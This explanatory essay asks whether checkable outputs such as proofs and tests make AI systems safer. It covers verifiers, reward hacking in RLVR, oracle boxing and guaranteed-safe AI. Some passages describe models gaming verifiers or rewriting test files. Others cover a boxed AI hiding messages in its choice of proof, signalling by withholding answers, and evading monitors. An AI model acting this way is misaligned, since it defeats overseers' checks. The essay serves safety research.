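# Do Checkable Outputs Make an AI Paradigm Safer?

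## What counts as a checkable output, and what "easier to align" can mean

An AI system's output is checkable if a computer program can decide whether it is correct in some stated respect. Examples include a mathematical proof in a formal language, which software can check step by step, code with tests, and a program with a formal statement of what it must do. A medical opinion or a business plan is not checkable in this sense, because people may judge it well or badly but no program can decide whether it is right.

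Some ways of building AI rely on checkable outputs much more than others. Developers may train a language model on mathematics and programming problems that a machine marks, or let a system act only through programs that carry proofs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about whether this makes the systems safer. One side argues that a checked output deserves trust no matter who or what produced it. Guaranteed-safe AI takes this idea furthest. It is a family of proposals that combine a formal model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The other side argues that when an automatic check is easy to run, developers optimize heavily against it, and the model learns to pass the check without learning the task.

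Both arguments depend on what exactly a check establishes. Software verification, which has dealt with that question for decades, supplies most of the vocabulary.

### A sorting program that does not sort

A specification is a precise statement of what an output must satisfy, and it may require less than its author wants. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for any input list, the program must return a list in which each number is no greater than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

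The repair is a second condition: the output must also be a rearrangement of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm this way in Rocq, a proof assistant (software in which people write proofs and a machine checks them). In ordinary notation, a function $f$ sorts if

$$\forall l:\ \mathrm{permutation}(f(l),\, l)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{sorted}(f(l)).$$

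The empty-list program now fails on every input except the empty list itself. Neither condition is enough alone, as four small programs show when each receives the list [3, 1, 2, 1]:

| Program | Output | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | [1, 1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |
| Returns an empty list | [] | yes | no |
| Reverses the input | [1, 2, 1, 3] | no | yes |
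| Sorts and drops repeats | [1, 2, 3] | yes | no |

The last program would pass if the developer had written "the same numbers occur in both lists" instead of "rearrangement". *Week 7*, a course chapter on formal specification, therefore requires both lists to contain the same elements, each the same number of times.

Even the repaired specification sets no limit on running time, and in an ordinary programming language a program could meet it and also delete a file. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, accept that developers may be unable to specify every property formally, and they name performance and fault tolerance as hard cases. Sorting is among the easiest useful tasks to specify. For larger programs, *Early Detection of JML Specification Errors*, a paper about formal annotations for Java, judged that writing a specification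 without errors is at least as hard as writing correct code.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output against a specification. It is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, points out that either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. Achieving both is harder, and Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, rules out a fully automatic procedure that is sound and complete for any sufficiently interesting question about what programs do. Meyer would generally give up some completeness, since a missed error tends to do more damage than a false alarm, though he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises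 too many false alarms.

Proof checkers get around the theorem by deciding only whether a particular proof of a program's correctness is valid, not whether the program is correct. They reject a correct program submitted without a proof. The person or system that submits the program must find the proof.

In research on AI training, a false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Programmers who work with bug-finding tools often mean the opposite, a harmless piece of code that the tool flags, and Meyer recommends dropping the term from program analysis for that reason. Even a perfectly sound verifier will produce false positives when the specification is weak, because soundness only guarantees that accepted outputs meet the specification, and an output can do that and still fail its purpose.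 The empty-list program is a false positive of this kind, since its output is in order.

So when something goes wrong with a checked sorting program, the fault may lie in any of several places.

- The program may be wrong. If it reverses its input, a sound verifier with the full specification rejects it.
- The specification may be weak. If it asks only for order, the verifier accepts the empty-list program and has made no mistake in doing so.
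- The verifier may be faulty. Suppose the specification is complete and the checker compares the output with the right answer position by position, stopping when either list runs out. Given an empty list, it stops before making a single comparison and accepts.

In the last two cases, the user sees a program that does not sort pass the check, but the repairs are different. One is to fix the checker that stops too early, and the other is to add the missing rearrangement requirement to the specification. Neither repair fixes the other fault. Rejections are also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that when an automatic prover fails on a program, the program or the specification may be wrong, the developer may have left out an annotation that the prover needs, or the problem may exceed the prover's abilities.

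### Checks in order of strength

**Example tests** run the program on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A sorting program given [3, 1, 2], for instance, should return [1, 2, 3]. Passing shows only that the program handled those inputs correctly, and a program that merely stores the answers to them would pass too. Failing is far more informative because, if the expected answer is right, one failed test proves that the program is incorrect. Huang and colleagues therefore compare a failed test to an experiment that refutes a scientific theory.

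**Property tests** replace the known answers with a general property and the chosen inputs with random ones. Claessen and Hughes built an early tool of this kind, QuickCheck, for the programming language Haskell. The claim of interest covers all inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) writes it as

$$\forall x \in X:\ pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

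that is, for every input $x$ that meets some precondition, the property $P$ holds between the input and the program's output. The set $X$ is usually too large to run through, so the test samples from it. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, draws 100 inputs by default. If a program errs on one in a hundred of the inputs that the generator produces, and the draws are independent, then a run of 100 misses the error with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. For an error on one input in a thousand the figure is about 90 percent. Larger samples shrink these numbers without bringing them to zero.

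According to *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), nobody can fit a program to the inputs of a property test, because the library generates them only when the test runs. This defeats a program that stores answers, but a program can still be fitted to the property itself. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order" on every input any generator could produce.

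**Type checks** analyse a program's text without running it. A type specifies what kind of data goes in and comes out, such as a list of numbers in both cases. If the language enforces its types strictly, the result holds for every input, which no set of tests can establish. But type checks usually establish little about what the program does, and they often require far less of it than tests do. A program that returns its input unchanged has the right type for a sorting program, and so does one that always returns an empty list. In languages such as Lean, which is also a proof assistant, however, a type can express the entire specification of a sorting function, and checking the type then amounts to checking a proof.

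**Machine-checked proofs** cover every input, and their requirements can be as rich as anyone manages to write down. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small component called the kernel does the final checking. The kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks it means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats these as separate questions. It also distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

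For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator and its isolated environment work, and that the person made no error in the trusted statement. A verified claim's trusted base is everything that has to be right for the claim to hold. For a program that runs in the world, the base also includes the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

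This order of strength holds only while the specification stays fixed. One can prove in a line or two that the empty-list program always returns an ordered list, but a single test that expects [1, 2, 3] shows that the program is wrong. People can easily forget to ask what was proved when they hear that a program is "formally verified".

### Training against a check

So far the check has come after the work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it also shapes the model that does the work. A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. One step of RLVR, as *ReSyn* (2026) sets it out, goes as follows:

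1. The training program draws a question and gives it to the model.
2. The model generates several candidate answers, which differ because each involves some randomness.
3. A verifier checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers like those that passed become more likely and answers like those that failed become less likely.

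Developers repeat this over many questions. The verifier might compare a number with a known solution, run tests or call a proof checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) says that rewards from such deterministic checkers are reliable and that the model cannot directly manipulate them. But Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) observe in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a verifier can accept a response that fails the intended task. They note that RLVR maximizes only the probability of acceptance, so correct answers and accepted errors count the same.

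In the sorting example, suppose the model writes eight programs, of which two sort correctly, one returns an empty list and five crash. If the verifier tests only whether the output is in order, three programs pass, and the update favours all three. If training went on until the model returned an empty list every time, the average reward would rise from 3/8 to 1 while the share of correct programs fell from 1/4 to zero. Training might equally well settle on programs that really sort. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so which one training reaches depends on something else, such as how often the model already tries each approach.

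Reward hacking means earning the trained reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward stands for, whether or not the model intends to cheat. It includes exploiting a weak specification, as with the empty list, and interfering with the verifier, as when a model with access to the test files rewrites them so that every program passes.

### Two senses of "easier to align"

The claim that checkable outputs make AI easier to align can mean either of two things, and people on opposite sides of the debate often mean different ones.

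Output assurance means having grounds to trust a particular output, regardless of its producer's motives or quality. If a sorting program comes with a valid proof that it meets its full specification, and the trusted base is sound, its output is correctly sorted whether a careful engineer or a malicious system wrote it. A developer can enforce this check with a gatekeeper, a component that lets an output take effect only if the verifier accepts it.

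Model dispositions, meaning what a trained model tends to do, including when no check runs, are much harder to establish. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because it would be unsafe to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about its alignment.

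In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. One can check a string theory textbook's accuracy by working through its claims, or by looking into the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. He also explains why the two are hard to separate in practice. A manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so how much assurance a clean review gives depends on whether the employee is trying to hide anything. The Lean manual distinguishes honest from malicious proofs for the same reason. The producer's character is irrelevant only when the verifier is sound and the specification captures everything that matters, and confidence in the output depends more on that character as the check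 gets weaker.

A paradigm can nevertheless do well on one and badly on the other. If a model submits proofs to a sound proof checker, every accepted proof is valid, even if the same model would mislead a user who asked it to summarize a contract, a task that has no checker. Training may even have contributed to the problem, if some of the verifiers were weak and the model learned to look for whatever passes. Conversely, a model that can earn reward only by doing the work properly might carry that habit into work that nobody checks. And a model with excellent dispositions may be used for advice and planning, where users cannot confirm any particular answer and must rely on the model's character.

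Whether checkable outputs make an AI paradigm safer therefore depends on both output assurance and the model's dispositions. How much assurance do checks provide in practice, given possible errors in the specification, the verifier and the rest of the trusted base? And does training against checks give a model better or worse dispositions than training on other kinds of feedback, especially in work that no check covers?

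## The theoretical case for preferring outputs that can be checked

The theoretical case consists of three arguments. Checking an output is often easier than producing it, a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a system that can release only checked outputs has fewer ways to do damage. These arguments concern how far the outputs can be trusted, and they give no reason to expect the model that produced them to have good dispositions.

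### Is checking easier than producing?

Spelled out, the argument from easy checking runs like this:

1. Checking a solution usually takes much less effort or skill than finding one.
2. People can safely use work that they are able to check, even if they could not have done it.
3. So people can safely use AI systems for a good deal of work that is beyond them.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines asking someone to recover two 1000-digit primes from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Similarly, factoring 8051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8051. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku puzzles as another example and connects the asymmetry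 to the recent success of reinforcement learning.

Complexity theory makes the idea precise. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to NP if an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in polynomial time when it also receives a suitable hint, called a certificate:

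$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \exists w,\ |w| \le p(|x|):\ V(x,w)=1.$$

Here $V$ is the fast checker, $w$ the certificate and $p$ a polynomial that keeps the certificate short. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, so that some problems have fast checks but no fast solutions.

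The alignment researcher Jan Leike treats this as one case of a principle that holds across many domains. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), his examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers who can choose a smartphone they could not build. A programmer can confirm a bug they would have missed once somebody points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. Leike extends the principle to academic research, including alignment research, which is why he wants to train AI systems to do alignment research. Where people cannot judge the work unaided, he would give them AI assistants trained on tasks that people can judge, then repeat the step for harder work. In an experiment he described, people found more flaws in summaries when they also read model-written critiques, though he called the effect subtle.

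John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory compares checking with finding only where checking is already easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a much wider disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to this point, because if checking is generally easy, delegating work is generally feasible too.

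Defenders of the principle answer that a client who wants a halting program can reject any program that does not obviously halt. The same approach works for numbers. Multiplying two primes is easy, but a client who receives only 8051 has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes. If the maker also supplies the factors, 83 and 97, the check is quick. The maker usually knows something that would make the check easy, and the client can insist on having it.

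This is a good reply wherever a certificate exists. A bug has one, the input that triggers it, but the absence of bugs is a claim about every input, so no single example can establish it. This is a problem for Leike's proposal, because a reviewer who relies on an assistant learns that the code is sound only if the assistant finds every bug that matters. Leike acknowledges that knowing when to trust the assistant remains an open problem. Sceptics add that some flaws may be hard to confirm even after somebody points them out, and that people would seldom notice such cases. They suggest looking for examples in contests for deliberately obscure C code. A defender who had looked at some results from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in C code replied that lay readers can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody points them out.

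| Claim to check | What makes the check quick | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| These are the factors of 8051 | The factors themselves | A program |
| This code violates its specification | An input that triggers the violation | Usually a program |
| This code meets its specification | A proof | A proof checker |
| This research argument is sound | Nothing that works in general | People, perhaps with AI critics |

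Complexity theory supports the argument only for claims that come with a certificate. Leike relies on an analogy to extend it to research arguments, where Wentworth's doubts fully apply.

### Trusting the proof instead of its author

No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and people can check a system's proofs with little effort. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base their case for controlling advanced AI on these two facts. The argument assumes that the verifier is sound and that its soundness does not depend on who submits the outputs. If both are true, an accepted output meets the specification even if its producer is hostile.

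George Necula applied this reasoning to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed, without monitoring it. His scheme works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The author writes a program and annotates it with facts that hold at certain points, such as the start of each pass through a loop.
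3. A tool combines the program, the annotations and the policy into a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The author proves the formula by whatever means, and sends the program and the proof together.
5. The receiver computes the formula again from the program that arrived, and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program runs with no further safety checks.

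Suppose the program adds up a list $a$ of $n$ numbers. A counter $i$ starts at 0, and as long as $i<n$ the program reads $a[i]$ and raises $i$ by one. The policy requires $0\le i<n$ at every read. The author's annotation is that $i\ge 0$ at the start of each pass, and the verification condition has three parts:

$$0\ge 0, \qquad (i\ge 0 \wedge i<n)\Rightarrow 0\le i<n, \qquad (i\ge 0\wedge i<n)\Rightarrow i+1\ge 0.$$

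In words, the annotation is true at the start, it makes each read safe, and each pass through the loop keeps it true. If an attacker alters the program in transit so that the loop runs while $i\le n$, the receiver, which calculates the formula itself, gets $(i\ge 0\wedge i\le n)\Rightarrow 0\le i<n$ for the middle part. This is false when $i=n$, so no valid proof of it exists. If the attacker instead makes the program subtract rather than add, the old proof still passes. The program then returns the wrong total but reads only its own memory, which is all the policy requires.

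Rice's theorem, which might seem to forbid such a scheme, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. To prove this, suppose an algorithm could, and assume that a program that runs forever lacks the property (if not, use the opposite property). Let $q$ be any program that has the property. To find out whether some program $m$ halts, we can write a new program that first runs $m$ and then, if $m$ finishes, behaves like $q$. The new program has the property exactly when $m$ halts, so the algorithm would decide halting for every program, which is impossible.

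The theorem does not stop Necula's receiver because, like any proof checker, it judges only the proof that arrives with the program. A commenter on Christiano's post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* makes the same point about an AI that hands over a successor with a proof that the successor is friendly. The verifier does not have to find a proof for an arbitrary program itself.

Requiring a proof means that the receiver rejects some good programs. If every program that runs forever had a proof that it does, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until one of the two produced an answer. No method can decide this for every program, so some programs run forever without any proof that they do. This may matter little for ordinary software, because an author can choose to write a program that is easy to prove things about. Developers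 have much less of that freedom with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes from Rice's theorem and related results that no sound, complete and fast procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. One of its theorems shows that a sound and complete verifier cannot always be fast, because verifying properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and for systems that can carry out any computation it is undecidable. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result does not cover language models with a fixed context and finite precision. For them, the theorem depends on NP-completeness and the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

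The other theorem is that a sound and fast verifier must reject some aligned systems. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, two systems exist that behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. The paper's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and that counts as aligned if $\theta\le 0.05$. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. Unless a test input falls in that range, a verifier can't distinguish the two systems, so a sound one must reject both.

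This proof covers only verifiers that learn about a system by trying inputs. A verifier that could read $\theta$ would only need to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition does give the verifier the system itself, so the theorem as stated is broader than what the proof establishes. The paper opens with a counterexample of sorts, the sorting algorithm, which people can prove correct for infinitely many lists in a finite number of steps. The verifier in the paper also receives no proof from the producer. The results therefore limit what an auditor can learn from testing a finished system, and how quickly anyone can analyse an arbitrary network. They do not rule out proof-carrying code, though they leave it with the practical problem that some networks may behave safely on every input and still have no proof short enough to be useful.

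### A box that lets out only proofs

The remaining argument is that even a hostile AI system should have little room to do harm if it can affect people only through its outputs, and a gatekeeper releases only correct answers to questions that people chose. AI safety researchers use the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) connects this idea to research on automated mathematics.

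*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, ends with the strictest version. One speaker keeps tightening the restrictions on an oracle, while the other looks for ways it could get around them. Eventually the system may only try to prove, in standard set theory, a theorem that people chose in advance. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. The sceptical speaker concedes that this might be safe but objects that it is now nearly useless. Researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work goes into thinking up theorems. If the system proposed the theorems itself, it would again have a wide channel for influencing people.

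Releasing the proof along with the verdict makes the box more useful, but it also lets the system pass out hidden information. A theorem normally has many valid proofs. Suppose one of them has 100 places where two steps could come in either order. The system can then choose among $2^{100}$ valid versions, and its choice carries 100 bits of information, enough for about twelve characters of text. In general, a free choice among $k$ proofs carries up to $\log_2 k$ bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano worried that a very intelligent system could use this freedom to hide a threat or a manipulative message in a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

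Christiano's remedy was to leave the system nothing to choose. The gatekeeper reports only whether it received a valid proof of the requested kind, and people recover the proof through a series of questions. They ask whether a proof of length 1 exists, then length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue symbol by symbol. They end up with the shortest proof the system could find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of that length. The gatekeeper always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the system cannot send signals through its timing. Christiano estimates that a cleverer series of about 80 questions would extract a proof a trillion symbols long.

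The gatekeeper can trust a "yes" here because it comes with a proof the gatekeeper has seen, but a "no" could be a lie. Christiano meant to deter lies by destroying any system that failed to answer and releasing any that succeeded. Commenters objected that separate systems might coordinate, each holding back harmless proofs until only a harmful one met the conditions. He later added a note that the scheme does not work at all.

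*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a later post, repairs part of it with interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power uses secret random numbers to question a powerful prover that it does not trust. Complexity theorists have proved that such a verifier can confirm the answer to any problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. That includes claims such as "no shorter proof exists", so the system can no longer pass off a longer proof as the shortest. It can still decline to answer, which the post calls potentially fatal because a system that withholds selected answers can steer people towards other questions. The computer also gives off heat and radiation, which Christiano had named as possible channels.

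So a weaker form of the argument holds. A verifier can reduce a system's influence to very little, but each reduction makes the system less useful, and the system can always signal by staying silent. Developers may not accept the loss of usefulness. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises that objection to systems that serve purely as tools, arguing that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that users can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer.

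### Correct outputs that do harm

All three arguments show at most that an output is correct, and a correct output can be harmful in two ways. First, the specification may allow many solutions, and the system may pick a harmful one. One of Christiano's examples is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI. Forcing a unique answer helps with this, since the system can no longer choose the harmful program. Second, typical solutions may be harmful, and then forcing a unique answer does not help. This would be the case if almost every cure for cancer also killed the patient.

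In other cases, the output is harmful because it is correct. An input that breaks into a bank's computers is useful to a thief only if it works, so checking it makes it more dangerous. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* lists finding software vulnerabilities and cracking cryptographic systems among the things that a boxed prover could clearly do. The problem is narrower because people choose the questions, so the danger comes from them and not from the system. But deciding whether a question is safe to ask requires judging the consequences, and the verifier can't help with that.

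### Whether anyone can specify what matters

The other main objection is that people cannot write down the properties they care about most. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, makes this objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, who expect future agents to learn mainly from measurable signals in the world. For example, a fitness agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a Spanish tutor's reward might depend on the user's exam results.

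Byrnes shows how a capable agent could score well on each measure by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, drugging the user to lengthen sleep, or bribing the examiner. If the reward also depends on human feedback, the agent can force people to give good feedback. Silver and Sutton suggest using a small amount of feedback to adjust how the system combines its signals. Byrnes doubts that this helps, because if every combination rewards dangerous behaviour, even a sophisticated method for choosing among them will still produce a dangerous one. He challenges Silver to write source code for a reward function that captures support for human well-being, and promises to show how an agent could exploit it.

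His argument is about a future agent that makes long-term plans and learns mostly by reinforcement. He regards the kind behaviour of current language models as some evidence of good dispositions, because they inherit much of that behaviour from human text. He claims only that nobody has a good reward function yet, not that one is impossible.

One commenter replied that the problem would hold back capabilities as well. Agents that learned to write papers and programs that merely looked good would be of little use, the commenter argued, so developers would have to solve much of the specification problem to make progress, and the solutions might carry over to alignment. Byrnes answered that developers could make progress while solving much less of it. A user could give an AI $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if it turned the money into $1 billion. The user would withdraw the money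 and spend a year looking for lawbreaking or other "funny business" before pressing the button. Byrnes thinks this would work until the AI became able to seize the button. He thinks people can eventually tell whether most valuable projects succeeded, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

The example supports the claim that people can make many valuable tasks checkable, but it also shows the limits of such checks. A program can confirm that a $1 billion withdrawal went through. Byrnes leaves it to the user's sole discretion to judge whether the AI did anything wrong along the way, and most of the safety depends on that judgment.

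Byrnes and Leike disagree outright about alignment research. Byrnes expects an AI that earns reward for such research to produce whatever convinces its judges, and he cites the field's long-running disagreements as proof that wrong arguments can convince people. Leike held that checking is much easier than solving in many domains, and that researchers could not otherwise have good taste in problems. The disagreements count against Leike's optimism, since critics have pointed out flaws in alignment arguments for years without settling the main questions. They count for less where a research claim can be tested by an experiment that others can repeat. For example, a second team can rerun a test of whether a monitoring method catches sabotage in today's models. But people most want to know whether the method would also catch a more capable model that was trying to evade it, and no one knows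 how to check that.

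## Guaranteed-safe AI: how the proposed guarantee works and what its critics say

A proof checker needs no information about the world to judge a theorem, but it can't tell whether turning up a heater is safe without knowing what the heater does to the room. Guaranteed-safe AI extends checking to such cases by adding a mathematical description of the environment, which lets a verifier work out an output's consequences before it takes effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a common framework for several such proposals. Its co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, who argued in 2023 that people can trust a proof whoever wrote it.

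### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes what would happen in the environment as a result of each output. The safety specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI system, or a single output, meets the specification. It also produces evidence that others can inspect. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

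Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but most safety requirements are about outcomes, such as whether a car's steering command injures someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind because they think tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The framework avoids both problems in principle, because the guarantee does not depend on how developers built the AI system or on whether anyone understands it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by another co-author, describes the approach as a way to contain a powerful system while getting useful work out of it. The guarantee provides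 output assurance and does not try to change the system's goals or other dispositions.

Unlike the rewards that developers use in training, a safety specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. For example, a system can fully meet a requirement to keep a tank below 50 degrees, whereas a system rewarded for every extra unit of output can always increase its reward by producing more. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition to relieve the pressure to optimize. It does not help if the specification is wrong, and they accept that a proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimizes for it.

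The paper grades each component on a scale:

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 4: a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
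| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The scales rank approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how likely they are to work. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, for example. The levels also have to be read together, because a level 10 verifier paired with a level 1 world model would produce a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody has reason to trust.

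Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and for some parts of self-driving cars. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read, or learning a range of possible models from data and tracking how probable each one is. They doubt that anyone can predict human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so the model would include a set of things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A model of a pedestrian, for example, might allow her to walk in any direction at any speed up to a run.

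Ammann distinguishes three kinds of guarantee that a verifier might give:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proved bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, for example that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15 degrees while it operates.
- A proof of convergence establishes that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran long enough.

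Convergence is much weaker than the other two. The computation has to stop at some point, and it may have missed an entire group of failures by then, so its estimate could be far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier of at least level 8, one that can compute at any moment how much of the space of possibilities it has left to cover.

### A gatekeeper for a heated tank

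Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a tank that must never go above 50 degrees. Once a minute it proposes an action $u$, the number of degrees by which to raise or lower the temperature $T$. Outside influences add a disturbance $d$, which the engineers believe never exceeds half a degree in either direction. Their world model is

$$T_{\text{next}} = T + u + d, \qquad |d|\le 0.5,$$

and the safety specification is $T\le 50$. When the tank is at 48 degrees, the gatekeeper accepts an action only with a proof that

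$$\forall d\in[-0.5,\,0.5]:\ 48+u+d\le 50.$$

The worst case is $d=0.5$, so the statement is true exactly when $u\le 1.5$. The gatekeeper accepts +1.5 and blocks +1.6, whether the AI proposed +1.6 by mistake or in order to burst the tank.

Now suppose the engineers were wrong and the disturbance can reach 1.0. The AI proposes +1.5, the gatekeeper accepts it, and the temperature rises to $48+1.5+1.0=50.5$. The proof is still valid, because it showed only that the tank would stay within the limit if the disturbance never exceeded 0.5, an assumption it did not prove.

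The engineers could have protected themselves by assuming a larger disturbance, at some cost:

| Largest disturbance assumed | Largest action accepted at 48 degrees | Temperature after that action if the disturbance is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | 50.0 |
| 3.0 | −1.0 | 48.0 |

Under the most cautious assumption, the gatekeeper blocks the AI from ever holding the tank above 47 degrees. That limit may be fine for a tank of warm water, but it rules out a reaction that needs 49 degrees.

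A gatekeeper that looks only one step ahead can also fail when its model is right. Suppose the heater works at once but the cooling takes a minute to start. From 48 degrees, an action of +1.5 and a disturbance of 0.5 bring the tank to exactly 50. The AI then asks for cooling, but another disturbance takes the tank to 50.5 before the cooling starts. To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to leave room for two disturbances by requiring $48+u+0.5+0.5\le 50$, so it can accept at most +1.0.

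Often there is no firm limit on the disturbance, only a low probability of large ones. Suppose the verifier proves that each decision, whatever came before it, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking the tank above 50 degrees. Over 10,000 decisions, which is about a week, the chance of at least one failure is at most

$$10{,}000\times 10^{-6}=0.01,$$

or 1 percent. Adding the probabilities gives a valid upper limit even if failures tend to occur together. Over a year of decisions the same sum comes to about 53 percent, so a figure that sounds negligible for one decision may be worth little to someone who runs the tank for years.

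This bound, too, holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and $n$ is 10,000, that lower bound is about 37 percent. Uncertainty about the model can therefore matter far more than the one-in-a-million figure, and only measurements of the tank can reduce that uncertainty.

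### Proofs for hardware, and code in place of networks

The tank's gatekeeper also relies on its thermometer and on the computer that runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably safe systems" would extend the proofs to this equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan as a response to attackers who have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware they ran on. Engineers would start with simple components such as sensors, memory and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these components into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts.

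Some of the proposed uses are modest, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or stop working after a certain time. The most ambitious version of the plan requires world models that engineers have verified against the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to need immense computing power.

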